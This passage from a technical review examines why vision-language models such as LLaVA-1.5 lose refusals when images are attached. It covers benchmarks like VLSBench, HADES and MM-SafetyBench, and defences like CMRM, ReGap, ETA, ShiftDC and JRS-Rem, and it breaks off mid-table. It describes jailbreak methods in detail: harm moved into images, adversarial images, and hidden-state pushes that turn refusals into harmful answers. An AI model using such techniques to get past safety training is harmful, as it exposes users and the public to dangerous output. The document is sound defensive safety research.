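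In most of the ten models in the Tokyo study, adding a blank image doesn't weaken refusals of explicit harm, at least for requests that the models refuse firmly as text. It did weaken them in LLaVA-1.5. The Tokyo results count against the idea that any image, whatever it shows, pushes these models' hidden states out of the region where refusal operates. A theory of lost refusals still has to explain moved-harm loss, which appears in all ten models and is predicted by both representation shift and failed transfer. Neither team tested the backbone language models, so their results don't show whether plain-text loss occurs.

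### When the text gives the picture away

A dataset can contain harmful pictures and still not test whether a model responds to them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Beihang University, call the problem visual safety information leakage: the text already reveals the harm in the image. In their notation, a judge $J$ rates a text $T$ with an image $I$, and leakage means that

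$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe},$$

so the judge reaches the same verdict without the image.

They measured this on four datasets with a version of Llama Guard that accepts images. On VLSafe, the judge rated 91.35% of the image-text pairs unsafe, and for 91.08% it also rated the text alone unsafe. The gap was below one point on the other three datasets too. A model can score highly on such data by refusing the text and ignoring the image, so a high score isn't evidence that it recognises harmful images. These datasets can still measure added-image loss.

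Leakage can also make a defence look better than it is. Hu's team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text examples alone, and its safety rate on VLSafe rose from 25% to nearly 100%, slightly higher than with fine-tuning on both images and text. They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs whose text is harmless by itself. On this benchmark, the same text-only training raised the safety rate from 6.6% to 14.0%, while the best method that trained on images reached 35.5%.

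Other models also did badly on VLSBench. Qwen2-VL-7B refused or gave a warning on 13.8% of the pairs, GPT-4o on 21.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 49.8%. Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o refused 5.2% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 refused none. These low scores may overstate the danger, because GPT-4o made the texts harmless by rewriting them as milder requests, and a model may be answering a request that really has become milder. A further filter removed rewrites that had lost their original meaning, but it also relied on GPT-4o's judgment.

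In a smaller test on 200 of the pairs, Qwen2-VL's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 29.5% when the researchers removed the image and left only the harmless text. Some of the responses counted as safe on VLSBench evidently don't depend on noticing harm in a picture.

The rewording in MM-SafetyBench doesn't remove every leak either. One of the sample prompts from Zhang and colleagues asks for tips on the activity in the image "to make someone feel unwelcome", which reveals the bad intent without the picture. Their pairs therefore test mostly, but not purely, moved-harm loss. A newer benchmark, *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), may help separate such cases. It labels each example by how well the harm is hidden in the text and in the image, and has been used to test 17 models.

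### Captions in place of pictures

If images are the problem, one remedy is to replace them with words. In the method of Gou and colleagues, the VLM first answers as usual and then judges its own answer. If it finds the answer harmful, it writes a caption of the image with the user's question in mind, and answers again from the caption alone. On MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with the written phrase, the harmless share of LLaVA-1.5's replies rose by 37.6 points, to 86.4%. (The paper's results table gives 32.1% as the starting average, but its own category figures average 48.8%, which matches the stated gain.)

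The result is hard to interpret because the method changes several things at once. It removes the image, puts the harm into words (the caption of an image with writing in it usually repeats the writing), and tells the model in the final prompt to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" way. That instruction must have contributed something, because the harmless share ended up above the 81.9% that LLaVA-1.5 reaches on the original text questions, and Gou's team give the instruction as the reason. On VLSafe, where the text already states the harm, removing the image was enough to restore nearly all the safety.

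Later results are mixed. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are safer with captions, but of the two VLMs they tested, only Qwen2-VL-7B had a higher safety rate (22.5%, up from 16.0%). InternVL2.5-8B refused more often with captions but gave far fewer warnings, and its overall safety rate fell from 17.0% to 11.5%.

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested captions on everyday dangers, such as a cyclist, photographed without a helmet, who asks for advice about his gear. Qwen2.5-VL-7B pointed out the danger in 33.0% of the unsafe cases with the image and 27.5% with a caption. The rate fell from 28.5% to 18.5% with captions for a version of InternVL2.5, but rose from 32.0% to 36.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision. Lou's team explain that the danger often lies in a small visual detail that the caption leaves out. Unlike the earlier studies, they count a bare refusal as a wrong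 answer, so a caption that only made a model refuse more would not improve its score.

The Wuhan team compared the caption method with other defences, using a prompt that asks for a general description of the image regardless of the user's question. Refusals on MM-SafetyBench rose from 36.5% to 51.2% for Qwen2.5-VL but fell for the other three open models. Gou's team had warned that a caption written without reference to the question may miss what matters for the answer. Captions seem to help most when the harm is already in words, such as a phrase written across the image, and least when it is noticeable only on close inspection.

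## Representation shift: image inputs leave the region that text occupies

On VLSafe, taking away a harmless photograph restored nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's safety, although the text stated the harm with or without it. The representation-shift explanation covers cases like this because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. The argument has three premises, and papers often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them:

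1. Image inputs sit apart from text inside the model.
2. Safety training shaped the model's behaviour only in the region that text occupies.
3. Refusal fails because image inputs lie outside that region.

American groups ran most of the experiments on these claims. The main Chinese contributions are the Wuhan team's work on the refusal boundary and a token-level study from Guangdong, Hong Kong and Chengdu.

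### How far apart images and text are

Researchers measure the separation either as a representation shift or as a modality gap, which here means the distance between visual tokens and text tokens. Liu, Shang and colleagues measured the shift and found that attaching an image moved the hidden states away from those of the text-only prompts. This happened even when the image was blank or pure noise, so the separation doesn't require any picture content.

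Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the gap. The team, from UCLA and Cisco, found that after projector training the visual tokens of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 lay more than 30 times as far from word vectors as word vectors lay from each other. To summarise the gap over all $K$ layers of the backbone, they use a score called the Modality Integration Rate:

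$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^{v}),\ \omega(\alpha_k f_k^{t})\big).$$

Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the visual and text tokens at layer $k$, $\alpha_k$ rescales them so that text tokens have an average length of 1, and $\omega$ removes outliers. FID compares two clouds of points by their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big).$$

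Despite the name, a higher rate means that image and text are less integrated.

A large gap between visual tokens and words does not necessarily produce a large shift in the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because the attention layers may pass little information from the visual tokens to that token.

Liu, Wang and colleagues at UC Davis, USC and the University of Wisconsin–Madison argue in *VLM-GUARD* (2025) that the gap between image and text representations blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which is clear inside the text-only model. This blurring would matter more for refusal than the size of the gap, because two groups of requests can both shift far and remain just as easy to tell apart.

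### How far refusal training reaches

LLaVA-1.5's backbone learned to refuse from text, but its refusals may extend to inputs with images, since networks often generalise beyond their training data. How far they extend has to be tested. Even with related photographs attached, LLaVA-1.5 did not give harmful answers to all of the HADES instructions.

Interventions count against a strict reading of the premise, in which refusal does not work outside the text region. When Zhang and colleagues moved the hidden states of image inputs across a boundary estimated from text, the models refused. D'Incà and colleagues added refusal directions taken from text to newer models, and at the vast majority of layers the models then refused unsafe image inputs more often than safe ones. Under the strict reading, a direction learned from text should not produce that difference. Zhang and colleagues' result is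 stronger evidence because it includes LLaVA-1.5, whereas developers may have given the newer models some safety training on images.

A weaker version of the premise still holds, in which the refusal mechanism works on image inputs but they seldom trigger it. D'Incà's team also found that safety-relevant features separate more cleanly after they removed the dominant visual component from the hidden states. We would expect this if an image adds a large shift common to harmful and harmless requests, which partly hides the difference between them.

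### Moving the hidden states back

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested whether refusals return once the shift is undone. Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), uses the correction described earlier. The vector it adds at layer $\ell$ is an average over $N$ prompts $T_i$, where $I_0$ is a meaningless image:

$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h^{\ell}(\varnothing, T_i) - h^{\ell}(I_0, T_i)\big].$$

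At best, the correction cut LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe answers to inputs with images from 61.53% to 3.15%, with little effect on its fluency.

Although Zhang and colleagues describe this work as observational, it includes an intervention, since the correction changes hidden states and the replies change with them. But the result may not show that the displacement weakened refusal. If the $N$ prompts are harmful ones that the model refuses as text and answers once a blank image is attached, the average difference is refused states minus answered states, which is close to the definition of a refusal direction. Adding it would produce refusals whether or not the displacement had been preventing them. According to Yang's team, CMRM does compute its vector from a safety dataset. A cleaner test would estimate the shift from harmless prompts, which the model answers with and without the image, and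 then apply it to harmful ones.

### Training a model with a smaller gap

Yang and colleagues tested whether the modality gap correlates with safety across several versions of LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V (the same design trained on better captions) and MiniGPT-4. They measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to the 750 HADES prompts with related photographs. The rate of unsafe answers had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap measured after fine-tuning, and 0.78 with the gap measured after projector training, before the backbone had changed. The gaps at the two stages correlated at 0.93, so models that start with a wide gap mostly keep it.

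These correlations rest on few points, since the paper lists gap values for only six checkpoints, one of which is the team's own retrained model. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and with five points, about 0.88. The points also aren't independent. The two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models have the same gap before fine-tuning (3.35), and so do the two 13-billion-parameter ones (2.69). The larger models have smaller gaps, but their larger backbone could affect safety by itself.

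The retraining test is more informative. The team trained LLaVA's projector again with an extra penalty on the distance between every visual token and every text token of the same image-caption pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert f^{v}_{a} - f^{t}_{b}\rVert^2,$$

scaled to match the ordinary training loss. They call the method ReGap. Instruction tuning then followed as usual, with LoRA, and without any added safety data. After fine-tuning, the original model had a gap score of 3.81 and the retrained one 1.85, lower than any other checkpoint on the list.

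The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, including Yang's own run of CMRM on the same model.

| Test | Text only | With image | With image, CMRM | With image, ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, related photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture | 2.6 | 31.4 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
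| MM-SafetyBench, writing | 2.6 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 45.2 | 44.8 |

(Yang's team attribute the text-only column to Vicuna, the backbone, although its HADES figure is the one Li and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5 without an image. They had 28.9% for the backbone.)

On average, ReGap removes 5.6 of the 38 points that images add. CMRM removes 5.2, far less than its original paper reported, perhaps because the test prompts, the judge and the source of the vector all differ.

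Both methods help most on HADES, where the text states the harm. With related photographs, each recovers more than a third of the lost safety. On MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, where the harm has moved into the image, CMRM gives no net improvement and ReGap gives very little. The representation-shift explanation predicted that undoing the shift would restore refusals in both situations. In this model, then, the interventions support shift as a cause of the safety lost when an image is added, but they give hardly any support for shift as a cause of the safety lost when the harm moves into the image. Failed transfer explains that second loss more naturally. Neither method removes the whole shift, which could explain the weak results on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, but a retraining that halved the gap score changed the FigStep result by only 0.2 points.

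The results for the other two models are more favourable. ReGap lowered ShareGPT4V's average from 39.5% to 30.6%, and its FigStep result from 46.9% to 35.1%, so moved-harm loss can sometimes be reduced. MiniGPT-4's average on HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. Most of that drop came from the adversarial images (59.5% to 14.8%), whose pixels are optimised to provoke harmful answers. An image optimised against one set of weights may stop working on another, so this drop is weaker evidence about the gap than its size suggests. The drop with related photographs was 17 points. Both models were trained on reduced data, and MiniGPT-4 couldn't follow the instructions in the other two benchmarks at all.

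Two further results don't fit the idea that a smaller gap means a safer model. First, the retrained LLaVA has a smaller gap than the ordinary ShareGPT4V (1.85 against 2.53) but is less safe on average (44.8% unsafe against 39.5%). Second, applying the penalty at the input layer cut unsafe answers with related photographs by 16 points, but applying it to the first three layers or to the last layer cut them by only about five, and slightly increased unsafe answers with generated images. The last layer determines the model's words, so if distance from text were what stops refusals, closing the gap there should have helped more.

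The penalty also changes more than the distance. For any one visual token $f$, a little algebra gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\lVert f - f^{t}_{b}\rVert^2 = \lVert f - \bar f^{t}\rVert^2 + \text{a term that does not depend on } f,$$

where $\bar f^{t}$ is the average vector of the caption's words. So the penalty pulls every visual token towards the average meaning of the caption. That brings image and text closer together, but it also puts some of the picture's content into words, which is the help that a model with failed transfer would need. A penalty that pulled visual tokens towards the average of all words, or towards the caption of some other picture, would reduce the distance without supplying the meaning.

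### Replacing visual tokens with words

A more drastic way to close the gap is to get rid of everything that isn't a word. Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, from Purdue University, start from the observation that word vectors come from a fixed list, while visual tokens can take any value. They suggest that the backbone, aligned on the listed vectors, treats visual tokens as outliers. To test this they replaced each visual token $e$ with the word vector most similar to it:

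$$e \;\mapsto\; \arg\max_{w \in V} \cos\big(e, E[w]\big),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $E[w]$ the vector for word $w$. The model then receives its usual prompt and, in place of the image, a string of words.

The main test uses the 265 harmful examples in the test set of SPA-VL, a dataset of images with questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of unsafe answers fell from 46.04% to 39.25%, or by 18 answers. This is the 7% reduction the paper highlights. The effect was larger in some other models and on 100 examples from VLSafe.

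| Model | SPA-VL, original | SPA-VL, words | VLSafe, original | VLSafe, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0 | 39.3 | 78 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.8 | 24.9 | 61 | 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.8 | 35.1 | 77 | 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.6 | 21.5 | 15 | 7 |

Ding and colleagues call this direct evidence that outliers in the embedding space are the cause. The effect is in the same direction across four models and two datasets, which is broader support than most of the evidence here has. But the replacement also changes at least three other things.

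The most serious problem is that the replacement names the harm. In the paper's own examples, offensive images become related harmful words. A model that then refuses may be reacting to those words, as it would to a caption, rather than to the return of its input to the region that text occupies. The replacement also discards most of the picture, since hundreds of finely graded vectors become entries from a word list. A model that can no longer make out the image may give a vague answer that a judge rates as safe. Finally, the vectors change in length as well as direction, because cosine similarity ignores length. If visual tokens are much longer than word vectors, as the distances in Yang's study suggest, the replacement also weakens the image's effect on the backbone.

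VLSafe is the better test of displacement because its photographs are harmless and the question already states the harm. Replacing each image vector with the nearest word vector roughly halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers on this dataset. Harmful words among the replacements are unlikely to explain all of that drop, though a photograph of a skier might yield words that fit a question about hurting people with skis. However, 40% of the answers were still unsafe when every vector in the input was a word vector, while nearly all replies are harmless when the photographs are left out. Either being outside the vocabulary is only part of the problem, or a jumble of several hundred words is so unlike ordinary text that it also falls outside the region. Testing randomly chosen words, or the nearest words with the harmful ones removed, would help to decide between these explanations.

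*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of Science and Technology of China, cites Ding's account to explain why harmful images get past refusal. Its defence masks suspicious parts of the image and strengthens attention to a safety reminder, which lowers the unsafe rate considerably further than *ETA* does. This result doesn't test Ding's account, because both steps could work just as well if visual tokens behaved exactly like words.

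### Which visual tokens resemble words for harm

An image's distance from text in general is a poor guide to whether the model recognizes the image's harmful content. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Risk Awareness Injection*. They took the backbone's vectors for a few risk words, such as "violence", "illegal" and "fraud", and computed their cosine similarity to each visual token at every layer of Qwen2-VL, using images from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

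The visual tokens were less similar to the risk words when an attack succeeded than when the model refused. The difference was small in the early layers and grew with depth. Wang and colleagues infer that the backbone can recognize unsafe content, but that the risk signal from the picture is too weak to trigger a refusal. They think the signal is weak because the projector places harmful pictures too far from the risk words.

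The measurement is a correlation, and the layer pattern doesn't fit well with blaming the projector. If the projector were at fault, refused and answered images should already differ where its output enters the backbone, but the difference is smallest there. The similarities in later layers are also hard to interpret, because the risk-word vectors belong to the input layer and later layers need not represent the same concept in the same direction. A low or negative similarity there may mean that the risk signal has faded, which is the paper's interpretation, or only that it has changed form. A simpler possible explanation is that the model recognises some pictures more easily than others, and that recognition leads to both higher similarity and refusal.

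The team then intervened. For each visual token $h_v$ whose similarity $s_{v,k}$ to a risk word exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they add some of that word's vector $u_k$ before the first layer:

$$h'_v = h_v + \sum_{k:\, s_{v,k} > \tau} s_{v,k}\, \frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k \rVert}.$$

Changing 0.5 to 1% of the visual tokens produced most of the effect. For Qwen2-VL, the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 49.4% to 4.7%, and other models lost little of their ordinary visual ability in tests.

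So a small push towards words for harm can produce refusals, which suggests that these models can refuse such pictures once the harm is prominent enough. But the push again helps by making the meaning clearer, not by reversing a shift in the representation. Every model also ran with a system prompt that lists forbidden categories, including violence, illegal activities and fraud, and requires a refusal if any part of the image relates to them. Adding the vector for "illegal" to a picture may therefore trigger this written rule, without needing the refusals that the backbone learned in safety training.

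The paper's comparison with other defences deserves no weight. On MM-SafetyBench, its reported rates for ShiftDC, a rival method that corrects hidden states, are 30% of the undefended rate across categories and models. The paper's own method also shows a constant ratio on DeepSeek-VL, about 15.3%. One of the resulting rates is 0.35%, in a category with 44 prompts, where a single harmful answer would give a rate of 2.27%. Counting answers could not produce such figures. The Qwen2-VL results for the injection appear here because they do correspond to whole numbers of answers, although the main text gives that model's rate as zero and the appendix gives it as 4.71%.

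### Anything added to a prompt moves the hidden states

The main objection to this argument is that a shift in the hidden states doesn't by itself show that safety has suffered. A longer question, a system prompt or a paragraph of irrelevant text also shifts them. The shift matters for safety only if it makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* tests the first requirement. The team gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and added either a blank canvas or filler text of about the same length in tokens.

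| Approximate tokens added | Refusals with filler text (%) | Refusals with blank canvas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 54 |
| 65 | 47 | 73 |
| 265 | 50 | 76 |
| 2,300 | 54 | 86 |

The canvas raised refusals above the starting level at every size, while the filler never did. An image therefore has an effect that an equal amount of text does not, which answers part of the objection. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show how far either addition moved the hidden states.

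The shift explains the direction of the effect much less well. The canvas made Qwen3-VL-8B and several commercial models refuse more. Refusals of such requests rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini, but barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. On requests that really were harmful, the canvas lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points, but it had the opposite effect in two open models. The colour and size of the canvas also mattered, although neither carries any information about the request. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found the same split between two models of one family, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

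Blank images contain nothing that resembles text in any of these models, yet they did not weaken refusal in all of them, so leaving the text region is not enough to disable refusal in VLMs generally. This leaves the narrower claim that in some models, especially LLaVA-1.5, the shift happens to point away from refusal. More recent versions of the explanation, from the Tongji and Wuhan groups and in ShiftDC, are therefore based on the direction of the shift as well as its size.

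## Failure to recognise harm, or failure to refuse it

A shift that leads a model to answer harmful requests could prevent the model from recognising the harm, or from refusing once it has recognised it. The answers can look much the same in both cases, so most of the evidence has to come from hidden states.

Recognising harm and refusing it are hard to separate because they usually occur together. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful text and answers most harmless text, so the average difference between the two groups reflects both recognition of harm and the tendency to refuse. Separating them also requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

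| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Normal refusal | Lost refusal |
| **Harmless request** | Overcautious refusal | Normal help |

### ShiftDC: images make harm look harmless

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that images make harm harder for VLMs to recognise. They took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each with three kinds of image, and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. In the harmful requests, the harmful content is in the image, and the text alone is harmless. They also made a text-only version of every input by replacing the image with a caption, which the VLM itself wrote, given the image and the user's request.

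At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using only the last token's hidden state. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, probes trained and tested on the captioned versions were right about 90% of the time. Probes trained and tested on the image versions were right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on text and applied to images labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as harmless, but only about 5% of the harmless ones as harmful.

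The team then measured how far images push hidden states towards "harmless". They defined a direction from harmful to harmless text,

$$g = \mu_{\text{harmless text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful text}},$$

and compared it with $m = h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}}$, the change in the hidden state when the image takes the place of its caption. For harmful requests that the model answered, the average $m$ had a cosine similarity with $g$ above 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). For those it refused, the similarity was below 0.2. Blank images also produced a push towards "harmless".

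Their defence, ShiftDC, subtracts the part of $m$ that runs along $g$ and leaves the rest of the picture's effect in place:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{image}} - \frac{m\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

On MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with a written phrase, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 53% to 10%, averaged over the eight clearly harmful categories. The rate stayed above 90% in the other five categories, which include legal opinions and financial advice. FigStep's attack success rate fell from 62.4% to 8.5%.

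ShiftDC's correction brings in information from the caption. Taking the dot product of both sides of the formula with $g$ gives $\hat h\cdot g = h_{\text{caption}}\cdot g$, so the corrected state lies exactly as far along the harmful–harmless axis as the captioned version. If the caption names a crime that the model had not recognised in the picture, the correction adds part of that information to the hidden state. We therefore can't conclude from ShiftDC's success that the harm was already present in the image's hidden state and that a shift hid it. CMRM doesn't have this problem because it estimates its correction from meaningless images.

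The correction also appears to do more than restore the model's behaviour on text. LLaVA's average ASR in the same eight categories was 22% for the text-only questions and 19% when captions simply replaced the images, both higher than with ShiftDC. (The text-only figure needs some caution, because the paper lists the same text-only rates for Qwen-VL, probably through a copying error.)

Zou and colleagues also asked the models a yes-or-no question about whether each request was harmful. The models were less accurate with images than with text, and ShiftDC raised their accuracy with images to about the level for text. This is the most direct test of recognition in this group of studies, but the harm in these requests is in the image, so a model can fail just by misreading the picture.

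### The Tongji hypothesis: harm recognised and answered anyway

Wei and colleagues call their alternative the recognise-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis. To avoid the ambiguities of implicit harm, they took requests whose text was explicitly harmful and added an image. They used 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. They sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered.

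In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the harmful requests that the model answered formed a separate group in hidden-state space, distinct from the harmless requests and from the harmful ones it refused. If images hid the harm from the model, we would expect the answered harmful requests to sit among the harmless ones. At layer 19, the main axis of variation separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the next axis separated refused from answered ones. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B gave similar results.

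Two studies probed the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but harmful and harmless requests were hard to separate in one and easy in the other. This is probably mostly because the harm appeared in different places. When a request names a crime, the hidden state contains traces of those words whatever the picture shows, whereas ShiftDC's probes had to detect harm that came only from the image.

However, a probe could separate the harmful and harmless inputs in the Tongji data by vocabulary or format, even if the model does not recognise harm. The harmless inputs are mostly ordinary questions about photographs, while the harmful ones are instructions for wrongdoing. Harmless requests with alarming words, like those in XSTest, would make a better comparison. Some separation of refused from answered inputs is also inevitable in the last layers, because the model needs a different hidden state to produce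 "I'm sorry" than to produce "Here are the steps".

The other evidence is that many harmful answers contained warnings, even when the harm was only in the image. In one example, LLaVA answers a request about hacking, then ends by noting that hacking is illegal. Wei and colleagues take such remarks as a sign that the model recognised the request as harmful.

Their count relies on a list of phrases. Some, such as "illegal" and "unethical", suggest that the model recognised harm, but others, such as "please note that" and "it is important to note", are also common in advice about cooking or tax returns. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless requests would show how many of these warnings are the model's usual style.

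Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, describe "delayed safety awareness", in which a VLM starts to comply and only later points out the danger. When they let two VLMs write longer and longer replies to harmful inputs, expressions of refusal or concern appeared mostly towards the end. They attribute this to content from the picture gradually passing into the written answer, where the model can recognise it more easily.

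On this account, a model that ends its answer with a warning may not have recognised the harm before its first word, when it would normally refuse. The explanation fits implicit harm better than it fits the Tongji team's main data, where the user states the harm and the model doesn't need to write half an answer to find it. The warning could also be a habit the model learned in training.

### Measuring the push from refusal to answer

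The Tongji hypothesis becomes testable with a direction that runs from refused to answered harmful inputs. Wei and colleagues call it the jailbreak direction:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}\rVert}.$$

Both averages come from harmful requests with images, so $d$ should mostly reflect the difference between refusing and answering, not the difference between harmful and harmless. It isn't perfectly clean, because the requests that a model answers may be milder than those it refuses. For any input, the part of the image's effect that matters for refusal is then the projection

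$$s = \Delta h\cdot d,$$

where $\Delta h$ is the representation shift that the image causes.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see how this works. Suppose that refused inputs average $(1,5)$ and answered ones $(4,1)$. The difference is $(3,-4)$, which has length 5, so $d=(0.6,-0.8)$. A harmful request has the state $(2,3)$ as text, and adding an image moves it to $(7,3)$. Then $\Delta h=(5,0)$ and

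$$s = 5\times0.6 + 0\times(-0.8) = 3.$$

So the image's push moves the state 3 units towards answering. Subtracting $3d=(1.8,-2.4)$ from $(7,3)$ removes this part of the push and gives $(5.2,5.4)$. The new state is as far along $d$ as the text-only state. It still differs from the text-only state by $(3.2,2.4)$, a push of 4 units at right angles to $d$, which may include what the model needs to describe the picture.

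The defence, JRS-Rem, applies this correction at every layer where $s$ divided by the length of $\Delta h$ exceeds 0.2. In the example the ratio is $3/5=0.6$, so the correction applies. In LLaVA, the ratio tends to be above 0.3 for harmful inputs that the model answers and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. Most ordinary requests therefore go uncorrected, and LLaVA's scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

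The near-zero result for harmless inputs suggests that adding an image doesn't push every request towards "answer" by the same amount. The push also depends on the picture. HADES has five generated pictures for each request, and when the team ranked them by how well they matched the text, better matches went with larger values of $s$ and more harmful answers. Every rank contained the same requests, so differences in wording can't explain this trend. The trend may also help to explain why related photographs weakened LLaVA's refusals more than blank or random ones.

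### Removing the push and adding it

Wei and colleagues estimated $d$ from 50 refused and 50 answered HADES inputs, and left those requests out of the evaluation. On HADES with generated pictures, JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 77.3% to 12.2%. For images that combine a picture with a written phrase, they added a control and varied how much of the component they removed.

| Change to LLaVA's hidden states | ASR on HADES (%) | ASR on MM-SafetyBench (%) |
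|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Half of the component removed | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| All of it removed | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Same amount removed along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

The reverse test started with harmful requests that the model had refused. Adding a push along $d$ turned 67.7% to 80.1% of the refusals into answers, depending on the push's strength, while pushes of the same size in a random direction did so in at most 1.6% of cases. A push as large as the average shift among answered inputs turned 79.9% of the refusals into answers. This is good evidence that shifts of the size that images cause can stop this model from refusing.

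A direction defined by outcomes will of course predict outcomes. The team's finding that answered inputs have larger shifts than refused ones is largely built into the definition, as one can see by writing out the difference. Let $\mu'$ stand for the averages of the same requests without their images. Then, for the inputs used to estimate $d$,

$$\bar s_{\text{answered}}-\bar s_{\text{refused}} = \lVert\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}\rVert-(\mu'_{\text{answered}}-\mu'_{\text{refused}})\cdot d.$$

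The first term on the right is always positive, so the left side can be zero or negative only if the answered requests were already much further along $d$ as plain text.

The held-out tests partly address this objection. Directions estimated from other datasets gave nearly the same ASR (within 1.7 points), and directions estimated from one category of harm worked on the other four, so $d$ isn't specific to 100 particular examples. But $d$ would also pass these tests if it were a general direction from refusal to answering, whatever had caused the refusals to fail. Subtracting enough of such a direction would produce refusals even in a model that had never recognised the harm.

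JRS-Rem may do more than undo the shift caused by the image. In tests by Li and colleagues, LLaVA gave harmful answers to about 26% of the HADES requests when they were given as plain text. Restoring the text-only position should bring the rate back to near that level, but it fell to 12%. The two studies used different judges, which could explain the gap, but the method is also likely to overcorrect. It estimates the shifts in separate passes through the model and then subtracts them layer by layer. If the estimates come from uncorrected passes, the correction at one layer carries forward to the next, where another is added to it.

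The problem is clearer with implicit harm, where the request is harmless without its image. JRS-Rem also lowered LLaVA's ASR on the implicit version of MM-SafetyBench, from 67.2% to 19.1%, yet returning the hidden state to its text-only position shouldn't by itself make the model refuse these requests. The hidden state may still represent the picture's harm in directions orthogonal to $d$, and this may trigger refusal once the shift against refusal is removed, as the Tongji hypothesis suggests. Or the correction may move the hidden state past its text-only position.

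The explicit MM-SafetyBench results cover all 1,680 questions, including some that are barely harmful. Only 972 belong to the eight clearly harmful categories. The ASR of 81.4% before the correction means about 1,370 harmful answers, so at least 395 came from the other categories, which cover politics and professional advice. After the correction, fewer than 200 harmful answers remained in total, so JRS-Rem must have changed the outcome for about 200 or more of these milder questions. This counts as success on the benchmark, but it also suggests a fairly broad push towards refusal.

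Attacks succeed less often on newer models, so there is less failure to explain. On HADES with combined images, the attack success rate (ASR) before any defence was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. JRS-Rem lowered all three rates, but the team ran the addition test only on LLaVA.

### The Wuhan refusal boundary

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the refusal mechanism still works when an image is present. They used a refusal direction taken from text (roughly the reverse of ShiftDC's $g$) at the one layer in each model where harmless text and refused harmful text differed most.

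They then looked for a refusal boundary along this direction. For each of 20 harmless inputs, they searched for the smallest push that turned the model's answer into a refusal, and took the median as the boundary $\tau$. They did this separately for text-only inputs and inputs with images. Next, they pushed 50 harmless image inputs per model by $\tau$ towards refusal, away from it, and at right angles to this direction. They also counted how many of the 972 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests were on the refusal side of the boundary without any push.

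| Model | Refusals when pushed towards refusal (%) | Pushed away (%) | Pushed at right angles (%) | Harmful text inside boundary (%) | Harmful image inputs inside boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
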